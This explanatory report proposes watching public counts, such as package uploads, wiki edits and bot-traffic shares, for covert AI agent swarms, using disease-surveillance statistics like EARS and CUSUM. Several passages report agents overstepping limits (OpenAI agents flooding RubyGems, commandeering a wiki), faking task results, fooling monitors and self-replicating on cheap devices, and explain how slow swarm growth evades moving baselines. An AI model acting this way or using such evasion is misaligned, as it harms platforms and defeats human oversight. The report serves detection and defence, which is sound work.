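# Detecting covert AI agent swarms from public aggregate data

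## What would a public watch for AI agent swarms look for?

In May 2026, uploads surged on RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share Ruby code. The registry's maintainers noticed within a day but took the surge for a malicious attack and a spam campaign, as Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) reported at the time. The public didn't learn that AI agents had caused it until four months later, on 11 September, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the packages came from agents running inside OpenAI.

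Detection from public aggregate data is a proposed way for outsiders to catch covert AI agent swarms early by watching public totals for larger increases than expected. The methods come from public health departments, which have long watched emergency visits and pharmacy sales for early signs of an outbreak.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It takes many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A swarm is many agents active at once on the same or related tasks, whether or not anyone meant them to communicate. A deployment is covert if its operator has not disclosed it or does not know about it, and outsiders cannot easily tell its activity from other traffic. Public aggregate data are publicly available counts over many users or events, such as sign-ups per day; companies keep logs of individual requests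 private. A series is one such count tracked over time.

### Three kinds of covert deployment

Sometimes the person running a swarm hides it on purpose and has every reason not to disclose it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes influence campaigns in which a single operator runs thousands of invented personas that adjust their message as people respond. That is largely a forecast, but attackers already use agents in computer crime. SANS, a security training organisation, recounts a campaign whose attackers built a framework around Anthropic's model Claude and left it to carry out most of the intrusion.

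In the best-known incidents of 2026, by contrast, a developer set its agents a task, the agents reached parts of the internet they should not have, and the public was not told. The RubyGems agents were looking things up on the web. Another group of OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they solved tasks. OpenAI seems to have known of this for months before it came out, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). If OpenAI indeed did not tell RubyGems about the attack there, then either it could not find the attack in its own logs or it found the attack and chose not to mention it, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026). An outsider cannot tell which happened, so the definition of "covert" has to include both.

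Moody objects to calling all this "rogue", arguing that the word anthropomorphizes the agents and hides the important questions. The objection has some practical relevance for a public watch, because whether a deployment is covert depends on what its operator has told people, and agents can flood a registry without any wish to escape or hide.

The remaining possibility is agents that nobody controls. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking in to other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which have happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Researchers have worried for years about what they call autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model deploys and spreads itself without human control. It would spread like a computer worm. An agent would scan the network for a vulnerable machine,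 exploit it, copy the model's weights across (or download them again from a public site), and start the model running there. The new copy would then do the same.

This is the most feared of the three because there is no one to arrest, no company to contact, and there may be no building to shut down. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Based on past trends, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach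 that level by the end of 2026, though they expected such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double. Anthropic's advice, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), was to harden systems but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

The best evidence on how near this is comes from inside the AI companies. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The motive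 was mundane, since agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

METR found that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale if the company were actively investigating. The company would first need a reason to suspect one, which a public alarm would supply if it worked. METR also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months, so its findings from March are a poor guide to what December's models could manage.

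### Who can see what

The developer can see the most. When agents run on its own systems, it can log their instructions, every action they take, and usually the reasoning they write down. But a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A developer that has released a model's weights for download cannot see what other people's copies do.

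A company that rents out cloud machines can generally see how much computing power each customer uses and how much data moves in and out, but it does not ordinarily read what the customer's programs are doing. The platform that receives the traffic, such as a package registry or a wiki, sees accounts, network addresses, email addresses and exact times. RubyGems had all of that information in May, and its staff could pause sign-ups and delete packages, but they still did not know what they were dealing with.

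An outsider sees totals and, on some platforms, can also read the items behind them. Kitts and colleagues analyzed the packages themselves, which anyone could download, without access to the model's reasoning. But an outsider needs a reason to start reading thousands of packages. A total is easy to follow every day, and can at most indicate the day and place to start reading.

For straying agents, the outsider's view is probably the worst of the four, and the effort should go into better logs at the developers. But a replicator running on television boxes has no developer's log and no cloud host, which leaves only the platforms it touches and whatever they publish.

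### The model from public health

Suppose a town's water supply becomes contaminated on a Monday. By Wednesday people have cramps, and many stay at home and buy diarrhoea medicine. A few of the sickest see a doctor on Friday, and a laboratory identifies the organism the following week. Sales of the medicine had risen days earlier, and a health department that tracked daily sales and knew what was normal for a Wednesday could have started investigating then.

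This is syndromic surveillance, which means watching for outbreaks through counts of symptoms or behaviour before any diagnosis is confirmed. Kelly Henning of New York City's health department explained the reasoning in the overview that opens *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004), a volume from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. American health departments built many of these systems after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to detect a large deliberate release of a germ. Their sources included emergency-room complaints, school absences and sales of over-the-counter medicine. The parts of such a system carry over to agents as follows.

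| Part | Disease | Agent swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A person with the infection | An agent at work in a covert deployment |
| Symptom | What illness leads people to do, such as buying medicine | What agents do in public, such as opening accounts or uploading packages |
| Baseline | The usual level and spread of sales for that day and season | The level and spread expected of a series when nothing unusual is happening |
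| Alarm | Sales that pass a threshold set in advance | A count, or run of counts, that passes such a threshold |
| Laboratory confirmation | A test that identifies the organism | Attribution: establishing that AI agents caused the anomaly, and whose they were |

A public watch would share some limits of syndromic surveillance, which is unlikely to pick up a single case. The watch would likewise be no help against one careful agent. Medicine sales also move for reasons unrelated to health, such as holidays and weather, and investigators have trouble tracing a rise in sales to particular patients. Similarly, package uploads can rise because of a popular new tool, a conference deadline, or a burst of ordinary human spam. The CDC overview suggests combining several sources, since an alert from one is more credible when others show the same change. It also lists reassurance as a use. A series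 with no unusual rise is some evidence that no large outbreak is under way, and it would also be some evidence against a swarm large enough to show up in the data.

Any such system can be judged by its sensitivity, its positive predictive value and its number of false alarms. Suppose ten swarms pass through a registry in a year and a watcher's alarm goes off forty times, six of them for six different swarms. Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here six in ten. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms with a real event behind them, here six in forty, or 15 per cent. The other thirty-four alarms are false. Lowering the alarm threshold would probably catch a seventh swarm but could not reduce the false alarms. This trade-off is why Henning called the predictive value of any single signal "extremely low" in systems tuned for high sensitivity.

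Lead time is how much earlier an alarm comes than discovery by other means. It matters most when the thing being watched is growing. If a replicator doubled every three days, an alarm nine days earlier would come when there were an eighth as many copies. Lead time also depends on which discovery the alarm is compared with. At RubyGems, an alarm on the first day would have come hours at best before the maintainers noticed, but four months before the public attribution to AI agents, provided that somebody had followed it up and reached the right answer.

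### Where the comparison is weakest

Agents, or the people running them, can find out what a watcher counts and change what they do, whereas norovirus spreads the same way whether or not anyone is counting medicine sales. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the usual methods for catching coordinated accounts rely on finding behaviour too similar to be independent, which agents can now avoid by varying their slang and posting at irregular times.

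Varying the style of uploads does limited harm to a watch that tracks totals, because a thousand uploads in a thousand different styles still add a thousand to the day's count. To stay out of the total, a swarm has to do less, work more slowly, or spread its activity over more places, and each of these has drawbacks for its operator. Whether the operator will accept them depends on the kind of deployment. A person hiding a swarm on purpose will accept them readily. Agents that stray in the course of a task mostly have no reason to, and in METR's tests agents were markedly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering. Replicators are harder to predict, because even if no copy ever tried to hide, defenders would remove the most conspicuous ones first, and the survivors would tend to be less noticeable.

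The other weakness is that no laboratory test for "agent" exists. This seems to me more serious, at least for anyone who has to act on an alarm.

A stool sample can show what is behind a rise in sales of diarrhoea medicine, independently of the sales figures. There is no comparable test for a surge in uploads. Investigators can argue from the style and habits visible in what the accounts left behind, as Kitts and colleagues did, but that gives a judgement rather than a test result. The developer can also check its logs and admit responsibility, as OpenAI did over the wiki, though this relies on the party with the most to lose. Even a perfect test for agents would not be enough, because many people now use agents openly and lawfully, and their uploads raise the same counts. The watcher needs to know both that agents caused the rise and that nobody had disclosed them.

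So nobody can yet reliably estimate the sensitivity or positive predictive value of a watch for agent swarms, because an alarm that nobody can confirm may still be real, and the number of swarms there have been is unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. But that list covers every kind of misbehaviour and includes only the incidents somebody found.

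## Which public data could show a swarm, and what do they count?

No public data series counts AI agents. Platforms publish counts of activities that agents, people and ordinary scripts all perform, such as opening accounts, uploading packages and requesting web pages. These counts differ in how much a swarm would have to add to them to do its work, and in how much a reader can learn about the individual items behind a jump.

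| Source and publisher | What one unit is | Usual delay | Finest public detail | What a swarm would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package registries (RubyGems, PyPI) | A new package or version; a registered user | Minutes | One package, with its account, time and code | Uploads from new accounts |
| Code hosts (GitHub) | A public action, such as a new project or a comment | Minutes to hours | One action by one account | New accounts and projects |
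| Wikis (Wikimedia, and thousands of small sites) | An edit or a new account | Seconds | One edit, with its text | Edits on pages that are normally quiet |
| Web-scanning services (urlscan.io) | A request to scan one web address | Minutes | The address and the result | Many scans of odd addresses |
| Traffic shares (Cloudflare Radar) | A percentage of web requests | Hours | One country or network, by the hour | The bot share, or the human share if agents pass for people |
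| Domain names (registries, through ICANN) | One name under an ending such as .com | A day | One name, usually without its owner | Batches of new names |
| Certificate transparency logs (several operators) | One website certificate | Minutes, at most a day | The host names on the certificate | Certificates for new names |
| Model routers (OpenRouter) | Tokens of text | A day | One model, or one app that names itself | The total for the model the swarm runs on |
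| Public blockchains | A payment or a registered agent identity | Seconds to minutes | One address and amount | New addresses and many small payments |

### Uploads, accounts and edits

Package registries are the most useful source for an outsider, because anyone can inspect the package behind each count. RubyGems and PyPI, the Python registry, also display their total number of registered users. An outsider can record that total daily and subtract the previous day's figure to get the number of new accounts per day.

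The watcher has to record uploads as they happen, because registries delete malicious packages, often within hours. A history rebuilt months later from what is still on the site can lack the uploads that mattered. Download counts are also public, but build servers fetch the same popular package thousands of times a day, so a few hundred agents installing packages would barely change the counts.

GitHub, the largest host for programmers' code, publishes a feed of public actions, which a volunteer project called GH Archive has stored hourly since 2011. GitHub also numbers accounts in order of creation, so the daily increase in the highest account number is a fair estimate of new accounts, though it includes organisations. The feed leaves out private projects, where people and agents both do much of their work.

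A wiki's recent-changes page lists every edit with its time and account, and the Wikimedia Foundation streams Wikipedia's list live. Approved bots on Wikipedia carry a flag, so a watcher can exclude them from the count, which is not possible on a package registry. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia and many smaller wikis, keeps the list for 90 days by default.

A site's size matters more than its software. Wikipedia has many volunteers checking edits, but a few hundred extra edits don't stand out in its daily total. Fifty edits in a day would be obvious on a nearly abandoned wiki, like the German-language one that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, but probably nobody is checking. A useful wiki monitor would have to collect the feeds of thousands of small sites in one place, which is tedious but not difficult.

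### Scans, domain names and certificates

A web-scanning service visits a page on request and reports what the page loads and whether it looks malicious. urlscan.io is the best known, and Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* page links to a similar tool. If the user leaves the scan public, the service's log shows which URL they submitted and when.

An agent that cannot reach a page directly could have a scanner fetch it, and each fetch would leave a line in the scanner's log. The total number of scans is a weak measure because security companies already submit addresses automatically in bulk. The addresses are more informative, since a run of scans of reference works, or of addresses ending in long coded strings, would be unusual regardless of the day's total.

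Domain name records could reveal a swarm that sets up its own websites for propaganda, fraud or control of other machines. The companies that run generic endings such as .com release a daily file of all active names through ICANN, the body that oversees the domain name system. Comparing the files from two days shows which names are new. Most national endings, such as .de, have no public equivalent, and since 2018 registrars have hidden most owners' details. Names also cost money, so a swarm has reason to buy only those it needs, which limits what an outsider can see.

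A website also needs a certificate to set up encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates record nearly all of them in public logs. Most entries are renewals. In March 2026 industry rules cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200, so the daily count rises even if no new sites open. Counting host names that appear for the first time is therefore better than counting certificates. This still misses a lot, because one "wildcard" certificate covers any number of subdomains, and agents that build pages on somebody else's platform need neither a name nor a certificate of their own.

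### Why the best series is private

People often name API traffic as the best signal. An API is the connection through which a program sends requests to a model, and providers measure the traffic in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Agents use many tokens because the program typically sends the model much of what has happened so far at each step. A swarm running on a hosted model has to use tokens even if it avoids registries, wikis and domain names.

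Almost all of these data stay with the model's provider. Companies release totals when it suits them. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. Occasional totals like this provide no daily values to compare, and they do not separate one large customer from a million small ones.

The main public substitute is OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to models from many providers and publishes token totals by model. In autumn 2025, its charts showed less than a trillion tokens a day across all models, under an eighth of what OpenAI's API alone handled. With the other large providers included, OpenRouter probably handled a few per cent of the world's API traffic at most. Both figures are more than a year old, and nobody outside the companies can calculate OpenRouter's share for December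 2026.

That few per cent is also an unrepresentative sample, because it comes from customers who chose to use a middleman, often to compare prices or switch between models. OpenRouter's count would miss agents that stray during a developer's own training or testing, like those on RubyGems, because they run on the developer's machines. It would also miss a replicator that carried its own copy of a model's weights. OpenRouter's coverage is therefore close to zero for two of the three kinds of covert deployment, however fast its totals grow. The third kind, a swarm that someone hides on purpose, might go through a router, but that person could easily avoid using one.

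Cloudflare Radar publishes two other partial substitutes. One shows the mix of models running on Cloudflare's own hosting service. The other ranks AI services by how often computers look up their addresses through Cloudflare's directory, 1.1.1.1. A computer can look up an address once and then send thousands of requests to it, so the ranking reflects how many machines use a service better than how much they use it. A service's rank can also stay the same while its traffic doubles.

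Blockchains are the only place where private dealings leave a public record. A public blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read, and it lists the sending address, receiving address and amount of each payment. Agents can already pay for a web page or a piece of data through a protocol called x402. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Human* page announces a waitlist for a Cloudflare service that would let site owners charge this way. Some projects also register agents' identities on a blockchain.

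The number of new blockchain addresses is nearly worthless as a measure, because a script can create a million of them for free. Large volumes of payments are harder to fake. A replicator that rented its own machines would have to pay somebody, so small payments to hosting companies would be a good series to follow if those companies took payment on a public blockchain and the watcher knew their addresses, which is a lot to assume at present.

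### Moltbook and the trouble with counting accounts

Most people would look first at account growth, and a site called Moltbook put that measure to the test in early 2026. Moltbook, which opened at the end of January, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents are supposed to do the posting. Most of them run on OpenClaw, free software for operating a personal agent. The site was not covert, but it is a good test because it advertised its number of registered agents and outsiders soon learned what made up that number.

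*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the site listed over 1.6 million by 5 February. Security researchers at Wiz had meanwhile found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register and could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

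One of those researchers may have created a large part of the total. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users and that it took only minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). If those users were still in the count of 1.6 million, his test made up over 60 per cent of it. Without them, the average owner had about 35 agents.

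De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12 per cent of those registered, had posted or commented on the site by October. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), 28.5 per cent of the 175,886 agents that posted did so only once. About 126,000 posted more than once, or 8 per cent of the 1.5 million registered.

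*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) states that the data cannot show whether even those were agents acting alone. Li tried to find out from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals less even. Among the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8 per cent posted irregularly enough to suggest human involvement.

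I would not rely heavily on those percentages. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something to reply to will also look irregular. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again, but the paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of what followed. In one, the accounts run by people came back first, and in the other, the scheduled agents resumed before their human operators had returned.

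When comments are counted instead of accounts, a few accounts can dominate the total. Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments analysed (32.4 per cent), nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through a list. Their wording was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, so a search for copied text could well have missed them.

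However, the figure of a third depends heavily on what Li's crawler collected. *Form Without Function* (2026), which used a different crawler, found a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February, about five times what Li collected in two weeks. If that peak fell on 5 February, the roughly 118,000 comments that Li dated to that day would be about 5 per cent of it, though the four accounts may well have written more than Li saw. Either way, a handful of accounts added over 100,000 comments in a day on a site that did little to stop them.

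A week later, activity shifted from comments to posts. According to *Form Without Function*, new posts rose to 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February while comments dropped below 10,000. Anyone tracking only one of these counts would have mistaken the shift for agents leaving or arriving in large numbers.

A jump in registrations is decent evidence that somebody has automated something, but very poor evidence of how many agents or people are involved. A monitoring team could still use it as an alarm. To judge size, it would be better to count accounts that act on at least two different days, and to publish with that count the share of all activity that comes from the ten busiest accounts. Moltbook is an extreme case, since established platforms usually limit sign-ups and require a working email address. Those checks slow a script down and make each account harder to create, but the number of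 accounts still doesn't show how many people or agents are behind them.

### How much of the traffic is already automated

Lawful agents and other bots already make up a large part of what these sources count. The most quoted measurements come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other people's websites. More than 20 per cent of the web uses its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. HotHardware's *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans* reports that bots made 57.5 per cent of requests in June 2026. At the end of September automated traffic was still over half, and AI agents were its fastest-growing part, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

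Yet TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's own public data, puts the bot share at 35.49 per cent for July to September, up from 30.13 per cent a year earlier. This share and the higher one given earlier can both be right because they have different denominators. The higher one covers requests for web pages, and the lower one covers requests of every kind. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests dozens of images and scripts, whereas a crawler often requests only the page. A baseline therefore has to use the same denominator throughout.

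How Cloudflare classifies a request as a bot matters just as much. It gives each request a score from 1 to 99, and Radar counts scores of 1 to 29 as automated and 30 or above as human. According to Cloudflare's documentation, several detectors contribute to the score, including one that looks for browsers running without a visible window. In its *Glossary*, Cloudflare reserves the narrower label "verified bot" for bots and agents that it has confirmed identify themselves honestly and do not abuse their access.

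Bot detection can miss AI agents that use an ordinary browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and post in forums on a test website, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. Their classifier, which used typing, scrolling and mouse movements, identified all seven, but it needs data that only the website's owner can collect. The test covered a small set of agents and tasks. If the result holds more widely, a covert swarm of browsing agents would mostly add to the traffic that Radar counts as human, so the bot share would fall slightly.

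Other jumps in the series probably come from Cloudflare changing its labels. The bot share averaged 35.16 per cent for most of September 2026, then rose on the 24th and averaged 39.63 per cent for the rest of the month. It rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, so TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification rather than behaviour. In June, Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests rose from under 2.53 per cent to 12.69 per cent, probably because Cloudflare had started recognising one of its agents. An observer unaware of such changes could easily have mistaken either jump for a swarm.

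Companies that sell bot protection publish figures too, mostly from their own customers' sites. HUMAN Security analysed over a quadrillion interactions in 2025 for about 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, and over 95 per cent of the AI-driven traffic it saw was in retail, streaming or travel. It divides that traffic into crawlers that gather training data, scrapers that collect data for immediate use, and agents that carry out tasks in a browser. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that traffic from the agents grew nearly 8,000 per cent in a year. It started from almost nothing, so it still made up only 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic in 2025.

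More recently, DataDome, another seller of bot protection, measured a 41.5 per cent rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). If that quarterly rate continued, the traffic would quadruple in a year. In Cloudflare's review of 2025, AI bots other than Google's accounted for 4.2 per cent of requests for web pages. These percentages are not interchangeable, because Cloudflare's is a share of page requests, DataDome's is a rate of growth, and another company's is a share of AI-driven traffic.

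Background bot traffic also varies widely by place. PPC Land reports that Virginia, which has an unusual concentration of data centres, produces 27 per cent of American bot traffic, while bots make up only 9.2 per cent of traffic in Mexico. A swarm in a Virginia data centre would be mixed in with more bot traffic than anywhere else in the country. A swarm spread across household devices in Mexico would be much more noticeable if Cloudflare recognised it as automated. It might not, since agents running on home connections are hard to tell from people by their network address, as Wang and colleagues note.

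Where publishers label declared agents, a watcher can subtract them from the counts. Radar separates verified bots by operator, and in September the agent that fetches pages for Claude users made 5.72 per cent of all verified bot requests. GitHub marks the accounts of registered apps, but it doesn't mark an agent that works through its owner's account, even when the owner is open about using it. On a package registry, that agent's uploads look like the owner's.

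## How do disease-surveillance methods turn counts into alarms?

Every disease-surveillance method compares a count with its baseline. The methods differ in how much history they need to estimate that baseline and in whether they use each day's count alone or add up evidence over several days.

In the formulas below, y(t) is the count on day t. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far daily counts typically lie from their mean. If a registry gets an average of 100 accounts a day with an SD of 10, a day with 130 new accounts is three SDs above the mean.

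### The EARS rules

The CDC first used its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) to watch for bioterrorism at large public events, according to its archived page *Early Aberration Reporting System*. Most earlier methods needed at least five years of past data. After the 2001 anthrax letters, health departments wanted something they could start using at once, and the EARS rules need as little as a week of data, as Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) explain in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*. An outsider who has just begun recording a registry's daily totals also lacks years of past data.

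The simplest rule, C1, compares today with the seven days before it:

C1(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / s(t)

C1 raises an alarm when the count on day t exceeds m(t) + 3s(t), where m(t) is the mean of the counts from days t−7 to t−1 and s(t) is their standard deviation. The standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of the seven squared differences from the mean by six and taking the square root.

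C2 uses the same formula and threshold, but its baseline is days t−9 to t−3. It leaves out the two days before today because an outbreak that had already begun would raise their counts.

C3 adds up the last three values of C2, counting only the part of each that is above 1:

C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1)

C3 raises an alarm when it exceeds 2. Three consecutive days at 1.7 SDs give 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1, which triggers a C3 alarm, although none of those days would trigger C2.

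Some descriptions give the threshold for C1 and C2 as 2 instead of 3. The rule is the same, because the EARS software subtracts one SD before comparing against the threshold, as *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* explains.

A three-SD threshold produces more false alarms when the mean and SD are estimated from only seven days of counts. If daily counts followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the watcher knew the true mean and SD, an ordinary day would exceed the threshold about once in two years. With seven-day estimates, Allévius and Höhle (2017) calculate in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* that the chance is 1.55 per cent a day, or about one false alarm every 65 days on each series. The next section discusses how this higher rate affects a watcher who follows many series.

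*What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applied the C2 and C3 rules to daily counts of online news reports about particular diseases in particular countries.

### CUSUM: adding up small rises

A swarm that adds a little to the count every day may never produce a day that is three SDs high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

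S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

S(t) is the running total on day t and starts at zero. z(t) is the day's count in SDs above the mean, (y(t) − m) / s, where the mean m and the SD s usually come from a fixed quiet period instead of a moving week. k is an allowance subtracted every day, and h is the alarm threshold.

The lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explain the two adjustments that turn a plain sum into this formula. A plain sum of ordinary ups and downs drifts away from zero over time. Subtracting k pulls the total down on ordinary days, so only a lasting rise bigger than k can push it up. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative stops a quiet month from masking a later rise. The best k is half the rise to be detected, so k = 0.5 is tuned to a rise of one SD. For that rise, no other method with the same rate of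 false alarms detects it faster on average.

Suppose a swarm adds one SD to every day's count. A single-day rule with a three-SD threshold then raises an alarm only when ordinary fluctuation adds at least two more SDs, which happens about one day in 44. The CUSUM rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day on average, so it should pass a threshold of 5 in about ten days.

The standard measure of a detector is its average run length, the mean time until it raises an alarm. When nothing is happening, this is the mean time between false alarms and should be long. It should be short after a real rise. The CUSUM figures in the table below come from SAS, a maker of statistical software, and cover only rises, with k = 0.5. The single-day column follows from the normal distribution.

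| Lasting rise in the daily mean | Single-day rule at 3 SDs | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (days between false alarms) | 741 | 335 | 931 |
| 0.5 SD | 161 days | 27 days | 38 days |
| 1 SD | 44 days | 8.4 days | 10.4 days |
| 3 SDs | 2.0 days | 2.2 days | 2.6 days |

With h = 5, the CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the single-day rule and takes less than a quarter as long to detect a one-SD rise. It is slightly slower only for large jumps. Lowering h to 4 shortens detection of a one-SD rise by about two days but nearly triples the false alarms.

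These figures assume that the watcher knows the true mean and SD, and that daily counts are independent. Counts from public websites often aren't independent, because a popular new tool can raise uploads for a week. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to average 200 days between false alarms averages only 38 when the correlation between successive days is 0.5. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day's count from those of earlier days, and to run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

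### An invented fortnight of new accounts

Suppose a small package registry records these daily counts of new accounts in an ordinary week: 98, 110, 90, 102, 86, 114 and 100. The mean is 100 and the SD is 10. On day 8 a swarm starts opening accounts, a few at first and then more. The CUSUM takes its mean and SD from the first week, with k = 0.5. C2 cannot start until day 10 because it needs seven baseline days followed by the two-day gap.

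| Day | New accounts | C2 baseline mean | C2 baseline SD | C2 | z | CUSUM S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 112 | – | – | – | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 110 | – | – | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 118 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 1.80 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 115 | 102.0 | 10.9 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 123 | 102.0 | 10.9 | 1.93 | 2.3 | **5.3** |
| 13 | 133 | 106.0 | 10.9 | 2.48 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| 14 | 145 | 107.9 | 11.2 | **3.32** | 4.5 | 12.1 |

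The CUSUM raises its alarm on day 12. Its total was 3.5 the day before, and day 12's count of 123 accounts is 2.3 SDs above the mean, so the new total is 3.5 + 2.3 − 0.5 = 5.3. That is above both 4 and 5, so either threshold gives the same day. C3 raises its alarm on day 13, when its sum is 0.19 + 0.93 + 1.48 = 2.60. C2 raises its alarm on day 14, when its value is (145 − 107.9) / 11.2 = 3.32.

By the first alarm, on day 12, the registry had received 78 more accounts than its first-week average would predict. That excess had doubled to 156 by the second alarm, on day 14.

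The CUSUM also estimates that the rise began the day after the total was last at zero. Here that is day 8, which is correct. Someone about to review a registry's packages would find that date about as useful as the alarm.

Part of the CUSUM's lead in this example comes from its fixed baseline. A single-day rule that compared every day with the first week alone would have alarmed on day 13, when the count passed 130.

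### How a slow rise hides in a moving baseline

C1 never raises an alarm in this fortnight. On day 14 its baseline is days 7 to 13, and the swarm was active on six of those days. The baseline mean has risen to 115.9 and the SD is 10.4, so C1 would need more than 147 accounts to raise an alarm, and there were 145. C2's baseline stops at day 11, so 142 accounts would have been enough to trigger an alarm in C2.

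The effect is stronger when growth is faster. Suppose the extra accounts double every three days on top of a steady background. Each day's count is then much higher than the last, but the recent high counts in C1's baseline also raise its mean and SD. C1's ratio levels off at about 2.6, so it would alarm only if an ordinary fluctuation pushed the ratio higher. C2's ratio would eventually reach 5.3 because its two-day gap keeps the most recent counts out of the baseline.

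Even with the gap, C2 does not alarm on a steady climb. If the count rises by the same number every day, C2's baseline mean lies six days behind today, and the baseline's SD is about 2.16 days' growth. C2 therefore settles at 6 / 2.16, or about 2.8, however steep the climb is. C1 settles at about 1.9. C3 would alarm, since each of its three days contributes nearly 1.8. If a swarm jumps to a new level and stays there, C2's whole baseline is at that level after ten days, so the swarm's activity counts as normal.

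In simulations by Hutwagner and colleagues, C1 flagged 60 per cent of artificial outbreaks and C2 flagged 71 per cent. The rules differ only in C2's two-day gap, and on data without outbreaks both raised no alarm on 97.2 per cent of days. A watcher therefore has little reason to use C1. A wider gap would protect against slower rises, but it would make the baseline older and so less suited to a series that is growing anyway.

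### Farrington: modelling season, trend and past outbreaks

Seven days of data cannot show that uploads drop every Christmas. In 1996, C. P. Farrington and colleagues published a method for weekly counts that estimates such patterns from earlier years, and European public health institutes came to prefer it.

To judge week 45 of this year, the original method collects the counts for weeks 42 to 48 of each of the past five years, which makes 35 values. It then fits a curve through them:

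ln μ(t) = α + β·t

μ(t) is the expected count in week t, ln is the natural logarithm, α sets the level and β is the growth per week. Because of the logarithm, β stands for steady percentage growth. The method assumes that the variance (the square of the SD) is φ·μ(t). The factor φ is 1 if cases occur independently of each other and larger if they come in clumps, as both infections and sign-ups tend to.

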